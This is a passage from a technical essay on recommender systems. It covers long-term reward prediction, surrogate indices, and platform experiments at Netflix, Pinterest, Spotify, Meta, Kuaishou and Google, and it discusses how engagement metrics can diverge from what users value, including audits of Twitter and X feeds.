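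A weakness of predicting later rewards is that the labels reflect what happened under the old policy. Suppose a beginner's lesson earns 0.2, and an advanced series earns 3 but only from people who have seen the lesson. The current system follows everything with a clip worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lesson's label is $0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65$, while the label for a clip followed by another clip is 0.95, so the model stops recommending the lesson. Q-learning can learn that the lesson followed by the series is worth $0.2 + 2.7 = 2.9$, as long as a few people in the log saw both.

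A supervised model could learn the lesson's value in two rounds of training. After the first, it would recommend the series to anyone who had seen the lesson, so the lesson would get a higher label in the next log. The site would have to keep showing the lesson to some users in the meantime. Longer chains need more rounds, so the case for reinforcement learning is strongest for courses, games, or products that people buy in sequence.

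A weighted loss or a re-ranker is a better choice than reinforcement learning for a shop whose customers mostly make unrelated purchases. A large subscription or video service has more to gain from reinforcement learning, provided it randomises some recommendations, records the probability of showing each one and can run tests for months. But none of the live tests above compared a full reinforcement learner with a supervised model trained to predict the same later rewards. A team considering reinforcement learning should therefore build the supervised model first and use it as the control.

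## Finding early measures of long-term value and testing them

A team that trains a recommender on later rewards has to decide which early actions deserve one. The actions should predict retention, but checking this directly takes more users than most platforms have. Suppose that 60 per cent of users return the following week, and a new ranking raises this to 60.1 per cent. To detect a rise of $\delta$ in a share $p$, by the usual statistical standards, each group in an online test needs about

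$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.001^2} = 3.84 \text{ million users.}$$

The 16 comes from requiring the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a test on 24 million users of Pinterest, the image-sharing site, in which a ranking change raised the number of active users by 0.1 per cent.

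Retention also responds slowly. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They report that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 28 per cent of it appears within two weeks, and detecting an effect that small takes 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect. Platforms therefore look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome.

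### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction. Let $Y$ be the long-term outcome, such as whether somebody still subscribes after six months. Let $S$ be the early measurements and $X$ what the company knew about the user before the test. From older data, in which the outcome is already known, the company estimates

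$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,\right].$$

It then computes this index for everybody in the new test. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

With a linear model, the company only has to multiply and add. Suppose that in the older data, each extra active day in the first two weeks goes with a chance of still subscribing that is 2 percentage points higher, and each finished series with one that is 3 percentage points higher. If a new ranking adds 0.05 active days and 0.02 finished series per user, the index predicts a gain of $0.05 \times 2 + 0.02 \times 3 = 0.16$ percentage points.

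This estimate is right under three assumptions. The first is that users were assigned to the new ranking at random, which an online test guarantees. The second, called surrogacy, is that the ranking affects the outcome only through the surrogates. Once we know a user's $S$ and $X$, learning which group the user was in must not improve our prediction of $Y$. The third, comparability, is that the same early measurements predict the same outcome in the new test as in the older data. The company can't check the last two from these data, because the older data lack the treatment and the new test lacks the outcome. To check them, it has to let some tests run until it can measure the outcome.

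Athey and colleagues made such a check with a job-training experiment in California. Six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of the direct estimate. Getting the same precision directly would have taken about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out changes in people's lives that the early data can't predict. But its narrow confidence interval covers only statistical error, not the bias that can arise if surrogacy fails.

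### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

Athey and colleagues give clickbait advertising as an example of how an early measure can fail. In data on informative ads, people who click often go on to buy. A misleading ad gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index built on clicks predicts too many sales. Adding time spent on the seller's site would reduce the error, because people who feel tricked leave quickly.

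The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe a streaming service whose new feature greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduces it among those close to leaving. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| | Loyal half | Wavering half | Average |
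|---|---|---|---|
| Hours watched per week | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Retention | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| Effect of the feature on weekly hours | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| True effect of one more hour on retention | +0.1 points | +5 points | |
| Effect of the feature on retention | +0.1 points | −1.0 points | −0.45 points |

In the older data, six more hours of viewing is associated with retention 28 points higher, or 4.7 points per hour. The index multiplies this rate by the extra 0.4 hours and predicts a gain of 1.9 points, but retention will fall by 0.45 points. If the company could tell the two groups apart before the test, it could include the group in $X$ and predict the change correctly.

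People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so older data exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing helps to retain subscribers. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which many methods based on ordinary user data gave biased estimates of the long-term effects of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

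A company can avoid this problem by comparing the results of many past experiments. Treatments were assigned at random, so the extra viewing they caused is unrelated to users' free time. The company can therefore check whether the tests that raised viewing more also raised retention more. But a treatment group that happens to contain more keen users will show higher viewing and higher retention even if the treatment did nothing. Across many small tests, these chance differences can make the effects on viewing and retention look strongly related when they are not. To prevent this, the company can randomly split each test's users into two halves and measure the effect on viewing in one half and on retention in the other. Bibaut and colleagues build a similar split into their method, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another correction for hidden causes.

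### Netflix's check against 200 past tests

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked how often a simple index would have led Netflix to the right decision. The 200 tests compared personalisation algorithms across 1,098 treatment groups. The index predicted the outcome, a daily measure averaged over 63 days, from the same measure on each of the first 14 days.

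The index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the treatments that the index would have launched, 79 per cent had a significant positive effect after 63 days and none had a significant negative effect. The index identified 65 per cent of all the treatments with a significant positive effect.

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because most treatments had no significant effect on either measure. It is also inconsistent with the article's report that 79 per cent of the 63-day results and 86.5 per cent of the index results were not significant, which would allow the two to agree at most 92.5 per cent of the time. The index overlaps with the outcome it predicts, because the first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average. Sixty-three days is also a short time for a subscription business.

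Still, running shorter tests may be worth the errors. Netflix could run up to four two-week tests in the time one two-month test takes. If each short test had a 65 per cent chance of spotting a success, four would find 2.6 times as many successes as one long test, provided that engineers don't run out of good ideas. Netflix later used 123 past tests to choose a better combination of early metrics, and by the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) it had computed the new measure for 257 tests.

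The experts in the 2026 workshop agreed that the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-term metric itself, is often hard to beat. They also distrusted complicated indices, because a team that can't explain why an index moved will stop believing it. But an early reading works poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for revenue when a company can earn more now by annoying its users. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied discounts at the Boston Globe newspaper. Choosing recipients by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. An index of several early measures gave estimates of the discounts' effect indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

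### Early signals in behaviour

A daily average is enough to judge a finished ranking, but training one requires a signal for each recommendation, and a single recommendation has a tiny effect on whether somebody comes back. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, faced this problem at Google when trying to increase return visits. They studied five surrogates: diversity, repeated consumption, high-quality consumption, topics that a user keeps returning to, and revisits to particular pages. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, report that training on these improved some longer-term outcomes.

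Pinterest's team chose its downstream rewards, which gave a supervised ranker credit for later actions in a session, by screening many candidates on past data. Wang and colleagues studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour on a given day that predicted at least three active days in each of the next two weeks, a level that about 4 per cent of these users reached. Given one user who reached that level and one who didn't, their model correctly identified which was which 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

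The result depended on how the team measured clicks. Counts of clicks seemed to predict a return, but people who scroll for longer see more images and so click more. The team therefore divided each count by the number of images shown and compared the result with the user's own recent median. For example, someone who usually clicks on 8 of every 100 images might click on 30 of 600 in one long session. The number of clicks is unusually high, but the rate has fallen from 8 to 5 per cent.

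By this measure, clicks and light browsing across many topics predicted less future activity. Saving images still predicted more, as did following a chain of related images and engaging deeply with several topics. A ranker that rewarded every click would have encouraged the shallow, high-volume browsing associated with staying inactive.

Pinterest also penalised images that users opened and closed almost at once without doing anything afterwards. The first version set the limit at one second for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period, engagement and retention fell among less committed users. The home feed was also taking activity from other parts of the app. The team then lowered the limit to half a second for less committed users. In a month-long test of the new version, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16 per cent and sessions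 without one fell by 0.40 per cent. Trends in active users were positive in both groups.

A third reward went to images unlike the user's established interests, if the user engaged with them. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent. All these signals came from correlations, so the online tests are the main evidence for them.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a more specific signal that links each save to later visits in which the user comes back to the saved image. The ranker can then favour images that people return to. This change raised active users by 0.1 per cent.

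Spotify likewise predicts whether a user will keep returning to a particular item. Maystre and colleagues observed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Their system combines the chance that a user tries a show with the future listening that trying it would add. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of trying a comedy show, which would add an hour of listening over the next 60 days, and a 10 per cent chance of trying a history series, which would add five hours. Recommending the comedy would add an expected $0.20 \times 60 = 12$ minutes, and recommending the history series $0.10 \times 300 = 30$ minutes.

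In one online test, this method raised the listening time attributed to recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days for the users it affected. Some of that time may have replaced music or other podcasts, so total listening must have grown by much less. A larger test found significant improvements for the app as a whole, even though the method controlled only a small part of it.

Predicting listening to one show avoids much of the noise in total listening. In offline experiments, it needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general method that tried to learn how each recommendation affected everything the user did later. But it misses any benefit that doesn't come through listening to the recommended show, and it suits podcasts with regular episodes better than news or one-off videos. New shows have no 60-day record yet, so *Impatient Bandits* (2023), also from Spotify, estimates their long-term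 appeal from partial data as listeners' first days come in.

### Asking users

It is often unclear from behaviour what people thought of a recommendation, but a platform can ask them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes the choices people make through settings and controls as the best evidence of long-term value, but only a fraction of users use them. Surveys can reach a representative sample, though a small one.

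In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of one of Meta's platforms how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, whereas most surveys cover only the item itself. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They also asked separate samples two more familiar questions, whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

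They then predicted whether each person would watch videos the next day. A model based on the user's past behaviour was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent, while the answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. A user's satisfaction with a video may therefore do little to predict whether they return the next day, though it may matter for other reasons.

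People who answer surveys differ from those who don't, so Meta weighted the answers. The basic method is again inverse propensity scoring, but with the chance that a user answers in place of the chance that an item is shown. Suppose half of users are heavy users and half are light users. Of the heavy users, 4 per cent answer, and 70 per cent of those who answer say they will return. Of the light users, 1 per cent answer, and 40 per cent of those who answer say they will return. The raw average is 64 per cent, because four in five answers come from heavy users. Counting each heavy user's answer 25 times and each light user's 100 times gives the correct figure, 55 per cent. Meta estimated the chance of answering from age, region, time on the platform and activity. Such weights can't correct the bias that arises if annoyed people are less likely to answer than otherwise similar people.

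Almost no views have a survey answer, so Meta trained a model to predict the answer from behaviour and content. The ranker moved a video up if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76 per cent and down if it was below 38 per cent. In a 14-day online test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36 per cent, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent.

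The tiny gain in sessions is not very surprising, because the survey was useful for information that behaviour did not contain, and a model that predicts answers from behaviour loses much of that information. The model seems to have been better at finding videos that people dislike. Neither next-day returns nor a 14-day test shows what happens over months, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge.

Kuaishou trains its ranker on survey answers more directly. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 per cent of views, and that users answer fewer than 2 per cent of those questions. This yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the clicks and watch times would outweigh the answers.

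The system therefore learns from surveys in a small separate set of parameters that the behavioural data can't change. The main model can use what this part has learned, and an extra term in its loss function pushes it to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. Two seven-day tests, in different parts of the app, gave these results:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
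| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Kuaishou asks its question only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This excludes most videos that people reject at once, so the model can't learn much about those videos from the answers. Meta showed its question after skipped videos too.

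### How Google measured ad blindness

The best-documented case of a short-term gain causing a long-term loss comes from search advertising. Showing more ads on a page brings in more clicks that day, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads (ad blindness). Good ads can make people pay more attention to them. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured both effects at Google in *Focus on the Long-Term*.

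A long test alone would not have been enough, because the immediate effect of extra ads changes with the season and with other updates to the system, which can hide the slower change in habits. Google therefore went back to showing both groups the same ads after the test, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) summarise in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had seen during the test.

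That gives an answer only at the end, often after about three months. For earlier results, Google also picked a new random set of users each day from those who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. They saw the same ads as the long-term treatment group but had a different history, so comparing the two groups showed the change in habits as it happened. In the ten cases Google plotted, habits moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

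Suppose a site shows 10 per cent more ads, and clicks per ad immediately fall by 4 per cent because there are more ads to choose from. Revenue rises by 5.6 per cent. Users then slowly learn to click less, reaching half of an eventual 7 per cent drop after 60 days. On day 14 revenue is still up by 4.5 per cent, so a site relying on an ordinary test would adopt the change. The gain is gone after about four months, and revenue eventually falls to 1.8 per cent below its original level. The comparison with new users would already show a 1 per cent drop in clicking on day 14. If the site knew the speed of learning from earlier studies, it could use that drop to predict the full 7 per cent.

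Google found that these habits depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. It built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term quality measures, and changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to user satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and business.

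One limit of the method is that Google identified people by browser cookies, so users who deleted theirs dropped out of long studies. The team doubted that this bias explained the results, since it would be odd for it to vary with ad quality. Each long study also supplied only one data point for the predictive model, which did not cover changes to the page's design.

A shop that re-ranks by profit could copy the design. It would show some customers the more profitable suggestions for three months, then return everyone to the old ranking and check whether those customers were now less likely than the others to click on recommendations. This would measure lost trust through behaviour rather than a survey.

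### Novelty, slow effects and reversals

Most effects do not change direction over time. The experts in the 2026 workshop thought that reversals get more attention than they deserve because they make good stories, and when Microsoft once searched its experiments, it found none in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But Sigerson and colleagues also say that reversals are more common with some kinds of change, including changes to content quality and attempts to extract more money from users, and value-aware ranking often involves one of these.

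YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had risen above the control group's after three months. Facebook removed quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

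Much more often, an effect keeps its sign but shrinks or grows. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily active users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later settled at 2.5 per cent. Part of an early jump like this is a novelty effect, as people try something because it is new. One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of every test for this reason. That would help with a brief novelty effect but not with a slow decline, so a team should extend a test if the daily effect is still falling at the end.

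Short tests also miss many occasional visitors. A one-week test includes every daily visitor but only about a quarter of those who come once a month. Retention has the most room to improve among these occasional visitors.

### Holdouts and guardrails

Slow effects can be measured with a holdout, a random group of users that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Because the other group is so large, a holdout needs only half as many users as each group in an evenly split test. Detecting a rise from 60.0 to 60.1 per cent takes a holdout of about 1.9 million users. A holdout of 1 per cent of 100 million users could detect a difference as small as about 0.14 percentage points.

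A company can hold some users back from a single change or from everything it launches in a year. A holdout from all launches shows whether the year's work helped in total, but not which launches did. Single-change holdouts are more useful for checking a surrogate, and even a few are valuable. But companies tend to keep only their most promising changes running, so they learn little about how well a surrogate predicts harm.

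A surrogate that passed this check can also stop working later. Even if engagement on day 7 has always predicted engagement on day 60, a team can raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification that day, without raising day-60 engagement. The company should test a surrogate for ranking changes on other ranking changes, and repeat the check once teams start optimising for the surrogate.

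Guardrail metrics track outcomes that a surrogate leaves out, such as complaints, page speed or retention. A new version must not worsen any of them by more than a stated amount. Pinterest chose the weights on its downstream rewards so that immediate engagement stayed level while measures of retention improved.

Teams often treat a guardrail as safe when the test shows no significant drop, but a small test will rarely detect one. They should check whether the confidence interval rules out a drop larger than the limit. If the limit is a drop of 0.1 points in retention, an interval from −0.3 to +0.1 fails, even though the drop isn't significant, while one from −0.05 to +0.15 passes. Teams should apply each guardrail separately to new, occasional and heavy users, since Pinterest's first penalty looked good on average but hurt its less committed users.

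### Effects on creators

A test that randomises users does not capture how creators respond to a change, or how sellers adjust their prices. Hohnhold and colleagues note the same limitation for advertisers and publishers. Suppose a new ranking doubles the views of cookery videos among the 1 per cent of users who are testing it. A cook's total views rise by 1 per cent, which is too little to encourage more posting. After a full launch, the cook's views would double, and more cooks would join. A small test misses this response. In a test on half of all users, cooks would respond, but the control group would see their extra videos too, so the comparison would still understate the effect.

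A platform can estimate the effect of a new ranking more accurately by giving it to all users in some countries and keeping the old ranking for all users in others, choosing countries where people mostly watch local creators. This design has less statistical power because each country counts as one unit, however many people live there. With twenty countries, it can detect large changes in what creators post but is unlikely to detect a 0.1-point change in retention.

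## Detecting when engagement stops tracking what users want

An online test can show that a new ranking makes people watch for longer or come back more often, but not whether they are glad they did. Many people say they regret the time they spend on apps they keep opening. Platforms usually assume that users are glad, on the grounds that nobody forces them to open the app. Economists call this revealed preference, the assumption that what people do shows what they want.

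### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill or may hope somebody takes the bowl away, and the host can't tell which by looking at the bowl.

In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

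- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the user would get from doing something else in the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

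The session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each worth $\bar v - W$ more than the alternative. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to grab the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs the user $W$. The expected session length $T$ and net utility $S$ are therefore

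$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the second number would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Let $q$ be 0.9 and $W$ be 1. In the third column below, the platform makes its content more moreish and nothing else changes, so $\bar v$ stays at 1.5. In the fourth column, content also gets better as it gets more moreish, so $\bar v$ is $1.5 + 0.4p$.

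| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session, if the user visits | Net utility, same quality | Net utility, rising quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.85 | 15.7 | User quits | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 19 | User quits | User quits |

With quality fixed, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.8 makes sessions 40 per cent longer and cuts the user's utility from them by 80 per cent. A team watching session length would see steady progress until $p$ passed 0.83, when the user would stop coming. In the last column, utility rises with engagement at first, then falls while sessions keep getting longer. Session lengths are the same in both cases up to a $p$ of 0.8, so the platform can't tell from them which case it is in.

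The same problem affects page design. If each thumbnail on a page has a 10 per cent chance of tempting the user's impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three thumbnails and 65 per cent with ten. More choice also helps the reflective self find something good. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement tends to put too many options on the page, though sometimes too few.

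### Noise and over-optimisation

A proxy can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is noise, as when someone leaves a video playing while they answer the door and the log records ten minutes of interest. Suppose that an item's true value and the error in its measured score are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An item that scores 2 points above average then has an expected value 1 point above average, and one that scores 4 points above has an expected value 2 points above. Choosing higher-scoring items always raises expected value, but by half as much as the scores suggest. More data reduces the error.

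The second kind of failure appears only when a platform optimizes the proxy strongly. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. In an example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a platform's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares is limited to 100 to represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers measure only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, because the other two are hard to measure.

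Here is one path that such a platform could take:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

From 2 to 10, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in total value, so a team that checked the proxy against past tests from this period would have found it excellent. Gaining the last 1 per cent of the proxy reduces total value by 12 per cent. More data on revenue and quality would not help, because the measurements were already correct.

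A team can tell the two failures apart by keeping a measure that nobody optimises, such as a survey score, and looking at its most recent changes. If the proxy is only noisy, gains in it should still bring smaller gains in the survey score. If the platform has pushed the proxy too far, the relationship between the two will have weakened or reversed over the past year or two.

### Failures that involve no temptation

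Engagement can also mislead when users know what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, if the content with the most engagement isn't the best content, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap, and the time each video takes is worth 1 to them. One good video worth 6 leaves them with 5. A series of five videos worth 1.8 each leaves them with only 4 but gets five times the engagement.

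Engagement metrics also count a favourite item and a passable one the same. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this problem with a platform that recommends two items at each visit. The user picks the better one or does something else. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and a great deal to a small share of users, but the platform doesn't know who these fans are.

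When the page shows two popular items, the user picks something 84 per cent of the time. Learning that a user is a fan of niche items can raise that rate by at most 16 percentage points, and very few users are fans. To find them, the platform has to show niche items to everyone else too, and users who aren't fans pick something from a list of one popular and one niche item only 76 per cent of the time. If fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so fans never find the items they would love.

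Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche items if the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. If the platform values each visit at 99 per cent of the one before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises users' utility by 53.4 per cent, without the platform having to measure utility. But engagement falls by 10.6 per cent at the first visit, so a platform that ran only a short online test would reject the policy.

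The 53 per cent figure rests largely on an assumption about tastes. If one user in a hundred is a fan of a niche item, the model sets its value to that user at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item. In the model, each fan gains more when fans are rarer, so the average gain never shrinks. Real tastes may be much less extreme. Besbes and colleagues also tried other distributions of taste, which the platform didn't know in advance, and in many cases still found a large gain in utility for a tiny loss of engagement. Because the loss is so small compared with the gain, a platform risks little by trying a small amount of exploration, even if the exact gain is uncertain.

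### What the user would do instead

Where engagement is a poor guide, recommending whatever users say is best for them can fail too. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains why. One of the three researchers once ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

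In their model, each item $i$ has an enrichment $u_i$, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation $v_i$, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest

$$\lambda u_i + (1-\lambda) v_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on enrichment. The options include something outside the platform. Here are some invented numbers, with $\lambda = 0.25$:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
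|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.50 |
| Outside the platform: gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.50 |
| Outside the platform: exam revision | 10 | 1 | 3.25 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the lecture achieves nothing, because gambling has the higher score. The science show scores higher than gambling and gives the user 6. If the cat video is added to the same page, the user picks it instead and gets only 2. An extra option can therefore undo the benefit of all the others, whereas in an ordinary recommender it can do little harm.

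If the user is a student who should be revising, the show is a bad recommendation because it replaces revision worth 10 with viewing worth 6. The platform's best option is to suggest the lecture, which the student will skip, or to suggest nothing, even though its metrics would count either outcome as a lost session.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, the best policy recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user may do instead:

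$$P(\text{chosen})\,u_i + \bigl(1-P(\text{chosen})\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{outside}}].$$

A real platform would have to estimate all of this. The method assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one, so an item that people often pick but rate badly must be tempting. The platform also has to ask users how worthwhile they find their time away from it.

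In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this policy gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes. A second test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but that dataset has no clicks, so Anwar and colleagues simulated them too. The results show that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't show how many people do. The model suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where people see each post whether or not they choose it.

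*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a similar idea to outings. Its recommender makes no suggestion when the user would probably choose better on their own, because a wasted trip across town uses up time and money the user can't get back. The evidence also comes from simulated people.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

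The best direct evidence comes from an audit of Twitter in February 2023. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

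The differences below are in standard deviations of scores in the chronological feed. If those scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would put the average tweet in the engagement feed above about 59 per cent of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
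| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The comparison with followed accounts shows that the ranking added anger beyond what came from users following angry people. But people liked the engagement feed slightly better overall, and the mismatch with their wishes was in the political tweets. According to Twitter's own online tests, people also spent more time on the service with the engagement feed. The company would therefore have missed the problem if it had looked only at an average across all content.

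Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell a lot and readers saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds.

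A platform could not copy this exactly, because the researchers ranked tweets by people's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict them, which would lose information. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of it. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), tested whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users ranked 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values common in those posts, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted.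 The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, which fits the idea that people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies a heavy weight, though X has since lowered it. The study was observational, and this part of it covers only 961 actions by 149 people. About 65 of those actions (6.8 per cent) were replies.

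The negative correlation is also weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than Milli and colleagues' survey, because someone who cares about kindness doesn't necessarily want to read posts about it. Neither audit randomly assigned people to use one feed or the other, so neither can show how using a feed for months affects them.

### The case for engagement and retention

Defenders of engagement have good arguments, and the strongest evidence for them comes from retail. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and co-authors, studies a randomised experiment in which a large online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched more and bought more. The paper finds that the retailer gave some weight to its own profit, but estimates that personalisation still substantially raised consumer surplus, the difference between what goods are worth to buyers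 and what they pay.

That estimate relies on revealed preference, since it infers what goods are worth from what people chose. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with 9 million consumers at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer. It avoids part of this problem by looking at what people did after their purchases arrived. Consumers shown personalised rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return a product than those shown bestseller rankings, and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. If personalisation had worked by tempting people into purchases they regretted, returns should have gone up.

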